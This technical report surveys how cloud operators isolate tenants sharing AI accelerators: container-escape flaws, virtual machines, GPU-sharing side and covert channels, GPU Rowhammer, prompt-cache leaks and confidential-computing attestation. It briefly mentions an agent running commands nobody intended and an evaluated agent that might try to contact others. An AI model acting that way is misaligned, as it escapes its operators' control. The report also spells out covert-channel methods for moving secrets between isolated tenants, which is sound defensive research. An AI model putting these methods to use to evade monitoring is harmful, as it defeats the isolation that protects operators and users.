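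It is also unknown whether the attacker used one of the flaws from September's bulletin. If so, NHN Cloud had two months to install the fix. Early reports described the case as an attack on the driver, as in the headline *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026). On the damage, ThreatRoundup reports only that the company hasn't confirmed any theft of personal data. NHN Cloud lists more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea.

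Some attacks on the host don't need a programming mistake. Rowhammer reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes research that used this technique on a GPU's memory to gain root access to the host, despite ECC, the error correction that is supposed to catch such changes. The A6000 is a workstation card, and NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory, so the result doesn't show that they have the same weakness.

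### How passthrough confines a GPU

A virtual machine takes the host's driver out of the path. On a Linux host, passthrough usually works as follows.

1. The operator disconnects the GPU from any driver on the host and assigns it to VFIO (Virtual Function I/O), the part of Linux that hands devices to virtual machines. As Red Hat explains, VFIO ensures that only one virtual machine owns the device.
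2. The hypervisor makes the GPU's controls appear inside the virtual machine, so that the customer's driver can operate the hardware directly.
3. The hypervisor gives the IOMMU a table of the memory that this GPU may use.
4. The customer's system starts, finds what looks like an ordinary GPU and loads its own driver.
5. When the customer leaves, the provider resets the GPU before assigning it to someone else.

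The table in the third step provides most of the isolation. Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and a virtual machine has 200 of them. Inside the virtual machine, addresses run from 0 to 200, but the hypervisor has placed them at 400 to 600 on the real server. (In practice it scatters them in small blocks, with a table entry for each.) When the GPU writes to address 10, the IOMMU sends the data to 410. When the GPU tries to access address 250, the IOMMU finds no entry in the table and blocks the request. Even a customer who completely rewrites the GPU's driver cannot give the GPU an address that leads to another tenant's memory.

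Like GPUs joined by high-speed links, two devices connected to the same switch inside a server can sometimes exchange data without going through the IOMMU. The operator has to configure the switch to send that traffic through the IOMMU, or give all the devices behind the switch to the same virtual machine. The customer also has much more direct access to the hardware than a container's user. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could let one customer leave something behind for the next, which is why the reset between customers matters.

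Passthrough reduces speed only slightly, since the GPU does its arithmetic as it would without a hypervisor. However, the GPU may write to any part of the virtual machine's memory at any time, so the host has to keep all of that memory in place and can't give the unused part to other virtual machines. Each customer also has to update their own driver, although an outdated driver mainly endangers that customer.

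Hypervisors have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports on one that worked in live sandboxes at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Reading the host's memory could expose the secrets of every tenant on it. Running code on the host worked only in laboratory tests. Still, the four toolkit flaws and most of the driver flaws above would have given an attacker inside a virtual machine only root access to that machine, which cloud customers already have.

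### Small virtual machines and filtered system calls

Many teams run everything in containers and don't want to manage virtual machines. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own small virtual machine, while Kubernetes treats the pod like any other. The virtual machine gets the GPU by passthrough and runs both the driver and the toolkit's helper. A malicious image can still exploit the helper, but the attacker then controls only the virtual machine running their own job.

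Kata's standard configuration sets aside about 160 megabytes of memory and a quarter of a processor core for each ordinary pod. A server with eight GPUs can run at most eight pods that each have a whole GPU, so the memory set aside for them totals about 1.3 gigabytes. Even if a pod with a GPU needs many times more, the total is small on a server with one or two thousand gigabytes of memory. The more serious drawbacks are that pods start more slowly, because the virtual machine has to boot and load a driver, and that it is difficult to give a pod less than a whole GPU. Operators also have to prepare a system image with the right driver for these virtual machines.

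gVisor, which Google developed, takes another approach. A program normally asks the kernel for files, memory and network connections through system calls. gVisor intercepts these and answers most of them itself, in a separate program with few privileges, so that a malicious job has little direct contact with the host's kernel. For NVIDIA GPUs, it checks each command against a list and passes permitted ones to the host's driver.

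This reduces the number of driver functions that an attacker can reach, but the driver is still shared, and flaws in the permitted commands can be exploited. gVisor also depends on the exact format of the commands in each driver version. It supports a limited set of versions, so an operator may have to wait for gVisor to support a driver that fixes a security flaw before installing it. The toolkit's helper also runs outside the sandbox. Wiz confirmed that an attacker could use CVE-2024-0132 to mount the host's files in a gVisor container, although the last step of Wiz's attack needed changes on some versions of Linux.

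In 2019, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured how much gVisor slows programs. Simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file could take 216 times as long. The tests did not involve GPUs, and gVisor's developers have since rewritten much of the code involved, so current figures are probably better. gVisor should have little effect on a model's calculations, which make few system calls, but it could slow a training job that opens millions of small image files much more.

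| Arrangement | Where the GPU driver runs | What a malicious job has to break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, shared | The driver, the kernel or the toolkit | Very little |
| gVisor | Host kernel, shared behind a filter | A permitted driver command, the toolkit, or gVisor and then the kernel | Slower file access, fewer supported drivers |
| Kata Containers | Inside a small virtual machine | The hypervisor, the IOMMU's protection or the hardware | Slower start, usually whole GPUs |
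| Full virtual machine with passthrough | Inside the customer's virtual machine | The hypervisor, the IOMMU's protection or the hardware | Reserved memory, more systems to maintain |

### TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators

Originally, a Google customer's virtual machine sent work over the network to a separate machine that held the TPUs, and only Google could log in to that machine. Since 2021, customers have been able to rent a virtual machine with root access on the computer the chips are attached to. Programs load data faster this way and are easier to debug, but customers now have direct access to the chips, and Google has to rely on its hypervisor to confine customers. Customers can rent one, four or eight chips of the TPU v5e generation, so Google may have to keep several customers apart on a single server.

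AWS uses the same basic method for NVIDIA GPUs and for Trainium, its own accelerator. Its Nitro system moves storage and networking onto dedicated cards, so the hypervisor does little more than divide the processor and memory and assign devices. This keeps the hypervisor small, which gives an attacker less code in which to find a flaw. The customer receives whole chips, one or sixteen in the first generation of Trainium machines, and runs AWS's driver inside the virtual machine. Several containers in that virtual machine would share the driver, as they would with NVIDIA's.

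A container needs less help from the host to use an AMD GPU. The image usually contains AMD's libraries already, so the operator only has to expose the device files, and no privileged program needs to search the image. AMD now offers a container toolkit, but it is optional. All containers on the host still share AMD's kernel driver. Azure rents virtual machines with eight AMD MI300X accelerators each, while Oracle offers the MI300X on bare metal. AMD's Instinct accelerators also support SR-IOV, which makes one device appear as several so that several virtual machines can share it. Red Hat considers SR-IOV to separate drivers more completely than NVIDIA's MIG, but with higher overhead.

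These designs have had less public scrutiny than NVIDIA's. Outsiders can download NVIDIA's toolkit and test it on a card they own, but they can't buy a Nitro server, and Trainium is available only through AWS. So a shorter list of known flaws is poor evidence that customers of the other accelerators are safer.

### When a container is enough

Many operators reply that all this matters only if tenants are hostile. If everyone on a machine works for the same team and is already allowed to read the same data, a colleague who breaks out of a container gains almost nothing. Red Hat makes a similar argument about images in *CVE-2025-23359*. It considers its products unaffected by that flaw, partly because the attack needs a specially made image and Red Hat signs no such images.

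This argument is reasonable, but it has to cover whoever wrote the code as well as whoever started the job. A trusted researcher who loads a malicious model file or installs a package like October's LiteLLM release is running a stranger's code in the container. An agent that writes and runs its own commands can do things nobody on the team intended, as OpenAI found in July. Red Hat's reasoning also applies only to its own images, not to others that a customer runs beside them.

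An operator can test the argument on a particular machine by asking what a job would gain from root access to the host. If the server runs only one team's jobs, holds no other team's secrets or weights, and has a node identity with few permissions, the job would gain very little, and ordinary containers are adequate. If a research notebook runs next to a production model, root access would expose the model and its users' conversations to the notebook. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, wherever several customers share a system.

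An operator can use different arrangements for different jobs. A company can run reviewed production software in ordinary containers on some servers, and send notebooks, downloaded models and agents to others where each job gets its own virtual machine. A provider can give each customer entire servers and use containers only to separate that customer's jobs from each other. Both depend on the scheduler never placing a job on the wrong machine, and whole servers are expensive for customers whose models need only part of one GPU.

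## Sharing one accelerator or one model server between users

A model that needs 10 gigabytes of memory leaves most of an 80-gigabyte GPU idle, so operators often put several users on one chip. NVIDIA, whose GPUs most of the research covers, offers four ways to share a GPU: time-slicing, Multi-Process Service, virtual GPUs and MIG. With each, users have some parts of the chip to themselves and share others. A program usually can't read another user's data through a shared part, but it can often detect when someone else is using that part because its own work slows down. This kind of leak is called a side channel, or a covert channel when two programs that aren't allowed to communicate use it deliberately to exchange data.

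### What each way of sharing separates

By default, programs share a GPU through time-slicing, in which the GPU runs one program for a short period, then pauses it and runs the next. Each program has its own page table, which translates the addresses it uses into places in GPU memory, so it has no address for anyone else's data. But time-slicing doesn't reserve memory for each user, so one program can take so much that the others fail.

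With Multi-Process Service (MPS), several programs run at the same time under one server process. An operator can cap how much of the GPU each program uses, according to Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, which recommends MPS for cooperating workloads. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, argue that a cloud must never use MPS between users who distrust one another. One of their reasons, that the programs' addresses are not isolated, conflicts with NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, which states that each program has a fully isolated address space. Their other reason, that an error in one program can end the others' work, is sounder. NVIDIA warns that this can happen between different users, and tells operators to put several users on one MPS server only if they can disregard isolation between them.

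A virtual GPU (vGPU) looks like a whole GPU to the virtual machine that uses it. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) explains that a manager program in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a fixed portion of GPU memory, while the machines take turns using all the compute units. Each machine runs its own driver. Azure, Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr rent out virtual machines with vGPUs, and Azure offered one series of them in 48 regions in 2025, up from five in 2022.

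MIG divides the GPU's hardware into as many as seven instances that run at the same time. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own path to memory, including its own memory controllers and part of the L2 cache, the fast storage between the compute units and the main GPU memory. NVIDIA also promises that a failure in one instance doesn't affect the others. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* compares several methods and describes MIG as more strongly isolated than MPS but inflexible, because it offers only coarse sizes that can't change as demand changes.

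| Part | Time-slicing | MPS | Virtual GPU | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | All of them, in turns | Common, with optional caps | All of them, in turns | Divided |
| GPU memory | One pool, separate addresses | One pool, separate addresses, optional caps | Divided | Divided |
| L2 cache | Common | Common | Common | Divided |
| Address-translation hardware | Common | Common | Common | Partly common on the A100 generation; NVIDIA reports a fix on the H100 generation |
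| Driver | Common | Common, plus the MPS server | One per virtual machine, above a common manager | Common between containers |
| Page-migration counters (GH200 only) | Common | Common | Not offered | Common |

On some GPUs, an operator can combine the last two methods so that each virtual machine gets a MIG instance and its own driver. If the operator assigns MIG instances to containers instead, the tenants still share the host. A tenant who takes over the host through one of the toolkit or driver flaws described earlier controls every instance on the GPU, however well the hardware isolates them.

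### Data left behind in memory

Separate addresses protect data only while its owner is using the memory, so the memory has to be cleared before the next program gets it. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit in these GPUs has a small, fast working area called local memory, which the affected chips didn't clear between programs. A program that read its local memory before writing to it could find another user's data.

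On one AMD graphics card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes of data from each query to a seven-billion-parameter model and used it to reconstruct the answers. The attacker needed to run programs on the same GPU. The attack was much more serious than most of the leaks described below because it required no timing measurements or guesswork.

Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some of their products. AMD announced a driver mode that clears local memory and stops different users' programs from running at the same time, but administrators have to turn it on. The researchers did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs, possibly because earlier research had exposed similar leaks there.

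### What a neighbour's timing reveals

Even if the GPU clears everything between turns, one user can still learn how long another user's turn lasted. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, ran an empty loop that was slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU paused it, ran the other user's program and then finished the loop. They subtracted the loop's normal running time from the total to find how long the other user had used the GPU.

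They repeated this while the neighbour trained one of 20 image-recognition models, and then used the pattern of turns to identify the model. Their average F1 score, which counts both missed and false identifications against the attacker, was 94.4%. Guessing would have scored about 5%. When the number of other programs running on the GPU kept changing, the score fell to about 50% in the worst case.

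Jin and colleagues found a different leak between virtual machines with vGPUs. A GPU keeps recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) so that it doesn't have to look up every address in a page table. The attacker's program fills the TLB with its own translations and waits for the victim's turn on the GPU. It then measures how long its translations take to look up, since those the victim's work has displaced take longer. The researchers used this method to identify websites open on another virtual desktop, with up to 91% accuracy, and to detect hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2.

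NVIDIA decided this was not a bug but told Jin and colleagues that newer designs would isolate the TLB better. The vGPU software could stop the leak by clearing the TLB after every turn, but the researchers expect this would slow programs too much for ordinary use. They tested desktops and games, so their results are only indirect evidence of what a neighbour could learn from a model server.

### Three leaks across MIG

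MIG should prevent both kinds of attack, since its instances don't take turns using the GPU and each has its own part of the cache. However, Zhang and colleagues found that all instances share the last-level TLB on GPUs of the A100's generation, contrary to NVIDIA's claim that each has a separate path through the entire memory system. Ordinary programs rarely need this TLB because each instance also has smaller ones of its own, but a program can crowd it deliberately, and a program in another instance can detect the delay.

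Zhang and colleagues tried this on Puzl, a commercial cloud that rented out MIG instances. They sent about 31,000 bits per second between instances, and 99.8% arrived correctly. They still sent 25,000 bits per second when the sending tenant was also training a model. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA says GPUs of the H100's generation no longer have this leak.

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports another one on the H100 and H200, in the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On these GPUs, a barrier in one instance also slows certain memory reads in every other instance, by less than 1% on average. This small slowdown matters because barriers are frequent. The GPU issues them every time it starts one of the small programs that make up a model's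 calculations. One answer from GPT-Neo, an older open model with 1.3 billion parameters, involved about 19,000 such starts.

An attacker who keeps timing these reads can therefore see how the activity of a neighbour's model changes over time. Gu and colleagues used three-second recordings of this activity to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. They could also distinguish when GPT-Neo was processing the prompt from when it was writing the answer. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they worked out the exact number of tokens from the writing time in 97.4% of cases.

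The attack worked on a server that handled one request at a time. When a server processes several requests together, an attacker may see a set of answer lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues say people mostly use MIG for lightly loaded models, where single requests are common. Changing the driver made no difference in their tests. They suggest that a victim could rent a second instance and issue random barriers there to hide the pattern, or combine many small GPU programs into fewer long ones. A second instance cancels much of the saving from sharing, and combining programs takes a lot of engineering.

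The most recent of the three leaks comes from a feature of one product, NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU so closely that the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. The GPU reads its own memory faster, so the hardware counts how often it reads each region of the processor's memory, and the driver moves heavily used pages (small blocks of memory) to the GPU. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and that all MIG instances share them. Each counter covers two megabytes and triggers a move when it reaches 256 reads.

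When a set is full and the hardware needs a counter for a new region, it takes one from an old region, and the old region's count restarts from zero. Two programs in different instances can use this to communicate.

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages until the counter is just short of 256.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough regions of its own to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
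3. The receiver reads its page a few more times, then checks from the speed of access whether the page has moved to the GPU.
4. If the page has moved, the receiver records a 0. If not, the count must have started again, so it records a 1.

This covert channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

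The counters can also reveal what an unsuspecting user on the same hardware is running. The researchers identified ten test programs with about 94% accuracy, but they had first altered the programs to keep data in CPU memory. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would leave few traces in these counters.

The driver leaks more information, because it moves pages for every tenant and slows down when one of them keeps it busy. By measuring the delay, the researchers identified 20 language models with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, which is probably closer to what a real attacker could expect. They could also recognise programs that ran only on the CPU, so even a tenant who wasn't using the GPU leaked information. A covert channel through the driver was about as fast as the one through the counters,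 but worked in only about half the attempts.

Finally, they estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, counting the prompt and answer together, with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. The 20 prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the answers 9 to 128, so the estimate reflects the length of the answer more than that of the prompt. The test used a single model, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, and one request at a time.

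*Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes other channels between MIG instances, including some that use changes in GPU memory frequency. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention MIGraine, a 2026 attack that detects page faults in a neighbouring instance even when each instance belongs to a separate vGPU.

### How much these leaks matter

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings about the GH200 but does not consider them a security issue. It argues that the leaked information is coarse, and that tenants who distrust one another do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share NVLink. They add that tenants on machines with several GH200s can still delay one another through the driver.

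The researchers have the better argument here, because they demonstrated the leak through counters and a driver that two tenants did share. NVIDIA's assumption about NVLink may also be too optimistic. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) reports leaks over NVLink between virtual machines on Google Cloud. The leaks were enough to recognise what another tenant was drawing in a graphics program with an F1 score above 88%.

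NVIDIA describes the leaks as coarse, which is fair for the side channels demonstrated so far. None of these attacks on MIG recovered the text of a prompt or any part of a model's weights. The attackers identified models from a short list they had already recorded, whereas a real neighbour might run any of thousands. Two fine-tuned versions of one model run the same operations, so these methods probably couldn't distinguish them. The number of tokens may show whether someone is summarising a long document or asking for a long text, but not what the document is about.

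Covert channels can carry exact data, and the amount depends on their speed. In the following table, a word takes up six bytes.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 1,000 words | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory barriers (H100) | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 31 seconds | 160 years |
| Page-migration counters (GH200) | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 6 seconds | 30 years |
| Last-level TLB (A100 generation) | 31,000 | 0.008 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 8 years |

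Gu and colleagues adjusted their figure for errors by multiplying the raw rate by 1 − H(e), where e is the share of wrong bits and H(e) is the information lost to them. The same formula would reduce the GH200's 8,500 bits per second to about 7,500. Even at 8,500 bits per second, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about four years. This route is therefore too slow for stealing a large model's weights, but fast enough for stealing keys, passwords and short documents.

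These speeds assume that the attacker already has a program inside the victim's instance that has read the secret and can send it through the covert channel. They do not measure how fast an attacker could take another user's data without such a program. If the program can reach the internet, it can send the secret out that way far more easily. Covert channels therefore matter mainly where an operator has blocked every ordinary route out, for example around a job that processes confidential data with downloaded software, or an evaluation of an agent that might try to contact others.

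The choice of sharing method depends on the tenants. Time-slicing and MPS suit members of one team who are already allowed to see each other's work. MIG, preferably with a virtual machine for each tenant, is reasonable between customers who can accept that another tenant might learn which model they run and how busy it is. A job that must be completely isolated needs its own GPU, either through passthrough or on a dedicated server.

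### Corrupting memory by reading it

A shared GPU can also let one user damage another's data through a Rowhammer attack. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in closely packed rows, so repeatedly reading one row in quick succession can flip bits in a neighbouring row that the attacker has no permission to access. Researchers have known about the attack in ordinary computer memory for about a decade.

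In 2025 Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed with GPUHammer that Rowhammer also works on a GPU. They used the A6000 workstation card, which has GDDR memory, the type common on graphics cards. By flipping one well-chosen bit in the weights of an image-recognition model, they reduced its accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The model's owner would notice that it had stopped working, but might not suspect another user.

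GPUBreach and GeForge, both published in 2026, flip bits in the GPU's page tables instead of in a model. A page table determines which memory a program can reach, so one altered entry can give an attacker access to other users' memory. GDDRHammer, also published in 2026, starts on the GPU and attacks other parts of the computer.

The standard defence is ECC, which stores extra bits with each group of data. A typical code can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. If it detects an error it can't repair, the program normally stops, so the attacker can still interrupt someone's work but can't alter it unnoticed. Owners of the A6000 have to turn ECC on. This reduces the available memory by about 6% and slows some models by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended turning it on after GPUHammer.

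ECC can fail when three or more bits in one group are wrong, because they may look like correct data or like a different error, which the code then "repairs" wrongly. GPUThor, the 2026 attack described earlier, got past ECC on the A6000 by varying the pattern of reads. Memory chips can also refresh heavily used rows as a defence, but this can create a new leak. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not so Refreshing*, used such a defence in GDDR memory as a side channel.

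Large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM and have ECC on by default. GPUHammer also tested an A100, which has HBM, and produced no bit flips. That result is reassuring but doesn't prove the card is safe, since the A6000 with ECC also seemed safe until someone found a better hammering pattern. MIG should help too, because each instance has its own memory controllers, so the rows next to an attacker's data should belong to the attacker. The A6000 doesn't support MIG. Operators who rent out workstation cards by time-slicing therefore run the greatest risk, and ECC alone no longer removes it.

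### Many users on one model server

All these methods separate one program from another, but users of one model server share the same program, so dividing the GPU does not separate those users.

Prompt caching can leak information between users. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, so servers often keep the key-value cache for that text and reuse it. Reuse makes the answer start sooner, so a user who measures the delay can tell whether someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening text.

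If a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second, a new prompt of 2,000 tokens delays the answer by 0.2 seconds, while a cached one causes almost no delay. An outsider who has a copy of a draft contract could send its opening pages and use the delay to tell whether anyone has been asking about it. This only confirms a guess, but guessing can reveal unknown text when that text is short. If most of a prompt is a standard form, an attacker could test likely entries for one field after another.

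In 2025 researchers at Stanford University tested 17 companies' model services and found that seven, including OpenAI, appeared to share cached prompts between customers. Several changed this after the researchers told them. Operators usually prevent such sharing by letting each customer reuse only its own cached text. In vLLM, an operator can attach a secret value to each customer's requests, and the server then reuses cached text only between requests with the same value. The server has to process common instructions once for each customer instead of once for everybody, which adds little work unless there are many customers with few requests each.

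Mistakes in the server's bookkeeping are more dangerous, because they can put one user's words into another's answer. In one attack, two users, Alice and Bob, were both greeted as Alice. The researchers who demonstrated it also built a defence called GIFT. It assumes that an attacker may control the serving software, so it protects users' data in a separate program, the monitor. The monitor runs in its own virtual machine, and no other program can use the GPU.

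1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key.
2. The serving software decides when to process each request and where to put its data, but sees only encrypted tokens.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, sends them to the GPU and records which user owns each piece of GPU memory.
4. Before each calculation, the monitor checks which data it will combine. It allows a user's data to mix with the model's weights but not with another user's data, and records the same user as the owner of the result.
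5. The monitor encrypts the answer with the owner's key and hands it back to the serving software.

In the attack on Alice and Bob, the corrupted server made the GPU use Alice's conversation when calculating Bob's answer. GIFT's monitor would detect that the calculation used data from two owners and block it. If the serving software misreported who owned a prompt, the monitor would use the wrong key and be unable to decrypt the prompt.

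Checking every number on the GPU would be far too slow, so Shi and colleagues rely on the regular layout of a model's data. Suppose a server processes 64 users' tokens together and represents each token by a row of 5,120 numbers. Each row belongs to one user, so the monitor keeps 64 ownership records instead of 327,680. Tracking a simple operation that adds a fixed set of values to every row would take about 2.3 million steps with conventional methods, while GIFT takes 129. Shi and colleagues worked out the rules for 29 families of GPU operations in advance, and the monitor applies them on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

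On servers with NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced throughput, measured in tokens per second, by up to 4.1% with the serving program vLLM and up to 2.3% with another, DistServe. A second version uses confidential computing to protect users from the machine's operator as well. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7%, or up to 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a quick draft of the next tokens speeds up the main model.

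These overheads are low enough for many services, but GIFT also requires changes that would be harder to adopt. Users need software that encrypts prompts on their own devices, which ordinary web and API clients don't have. Developers have to write part of each rule by hand, so a new GPU operation can't be used until someone has analysed it. If the operation's code is secret, developers can only estimate the rule from tests, and the estimate may miss a leak. GIFT also prevents the serving software from reading or changing the text, which some services do to filter prompts.

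Shi and colleagues exclude side channels from the attacks GIFT is meant to stop. It would probably prevent the prompt-cache leak anyway, because it adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so the serving software can't detect that two users have sent the same text. But another user on the same GPU could still measure when the model starts and how long it takes to answer.

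## Confidential computing on accelerators

The methods that separate tenants still leave the machines' operator with access to everything. Its administrators control the hypervisor, which can normally read every virtual machine's memory, and its technicians can open the servers. Confidential computing aims to let a customer use a machine without trusting its operator. The processor and the GPU run the customer's code in a protected area that the operator's software can't read, and they provide an attestation report that the customer can check before sending any data.

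Confidential computing protects the data's secrecy and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. It doesn't keep the service running, because the operator can still switch the machine off. It also doesn't fix flaws in the customer's own software, so an attacker who exploits one in a model server inside the protected area can read the prompts there.

### An H100 session from start to finish

Intel and AMD built the first part of this protection into their processors as TDX and SEV-SNP, respectively. A GPU can't use it directly, because the processor stops other devices from reading the protected memory. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own confidential mode. The steps below combine NVIDIA's description with *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 analysis by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University.

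1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory and sets up a hardware firewall before the rest of the server can reach the GPU.
2. The operator starts a protected virtual machine and gives it the GPU by passthrough. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never receives.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 session keys from it, for different kinds and directions of traffic.
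4. A verifier program in the virtual machine authenticates the GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 during manufacture, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The verifier checks the chain and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU signs an attestation report with 64 records, each containing a measurement, which is a hash of some part of its firmware or settings. The verifier compares them with the correct values that NVIDIA publishes. The driver accepts no work until the user or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready.
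6. The virtual machine sends evidence about itself and the GPU to a key server. If the evidence satisfies the model owner's rules, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The driver encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the GPU can also reach. The operator can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data.
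8. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it into a locked-down region of its own memory. Prompts and answers cross in the same way.
9. When the customer leaves, the operator resets the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes its memory.

The H100 relies on the firewall, not encryption, to protect the data in its memory. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from everyday physical tools because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip. On the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are separate, the GPU encrypts the traffic to them, according to NVIDIA release notes (2025).

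Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the address range through which a host normally controls an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, but NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them mattered.

### Which measurements release the key

The key server is similar to a secret manager, except that it checks the hardware and software as well as the identity of the requesting program. Suppose a company rents GPUs from a provider it doesn't fully trust. It stores its weights encrypted on the provider's systems and runs the key server in its own building. A reasonable set of rules for the key server would be as follows.

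| What the key server checks | What it compares it with | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPU certificate | NVIDIA's root certificate and revocation service | The GPU is fake, or NVIDIA no longer vouches for it |
| GPU mode | Full confidential mode | Someone has turned on debugging, which disables the protections |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's reference values for that version | Someone has altered the firmware |
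| GPU driver | NVIDIA's reference values and the company's list of approved versions | Someone has altered the driver, or installed a version the company hasn't approved |
| Virtual machine | Hashes the company recorded when it built the system image | Someone has added or changed a program |
| Random number in the report | The number the server sent with this request | Someone is replaying an old report |

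Suppose the company has approved driver 595.71.05, and an engineer builds a new image with the older 580.65.06. The verifier reads the version from the GPU's report and fetches NVIDIA's reference values for that version. These match because the driver is genuine. A key server that checked only whether attestation had succeeded would release the key, even if the old driver had a known flaw. Checking the version against the company's own list of approved drivers prevents this. The new image would also fail the check on the virtual machine because the image's hash has changed.

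An altered driver that reports the approved version fails earlier, when its measurements don't match NVIDIA's reference values. A driver also fails if NVIDIA hasn't published reference values for it, because the verifier has nothing to compare its measurements with. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of firmware, driver and mode, and the status of the reference values for each.

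These rules make updates harder. The company has to approve a new driver before installing it, or its servers won't load the model when they restart. It then has to remove the old version from the list, or an intruder could reinstall it to exploit a flaw that the update fixed. Attestation usually happens only at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, so a server that passed months ago may still be running a driver that the company has since removed from the list. NVIDIA recommends repeating the check regularly.

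Attestation depends on digital signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

### What Blackwell and later systems change

NVIDIA's first software for the H100 allowed each protected virtual machine only one GPU, which is too little for a large model. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe for Hopper, the H100's generation. It gives one customer all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, to save time, not traffic between the GPUs, so an operator who tapped the links between GPUs could read the data.

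The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic too, across up to eight GPUs. On servers with its B300 GPU, operators can also divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two protected virtual machines on separate pairs of GPUs in one server, and each could see only its own pair. Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, a seller of confidential cloud computing, also found that customers can't verify the software that creates these groups or the routing tables that determine where the switches send data. The operator controls both, so customers have to trust the operator for this part.

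NVIDIA extends the protected area to a whole rack in the generation after Blackwell. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

Newer hardware may also make bounce buffers unnecessary. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a standard called TDISP, under which a protected virtual machine can accept a GPU as trusted and let it read protected memory directly. The hardware then encrypts the connection. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that Linux added its first support for the new method in February 2026.

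NVIDIA has also begun to offer confidential computing without a hypervisor, under the name Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the launch to 21 October 2026. The product is for AI companies that rent entire servers from a cloud provider or place their models in another company's data centre. The AI company runs and verifies the system itself.

### Can several tenants share one confidential GPU?

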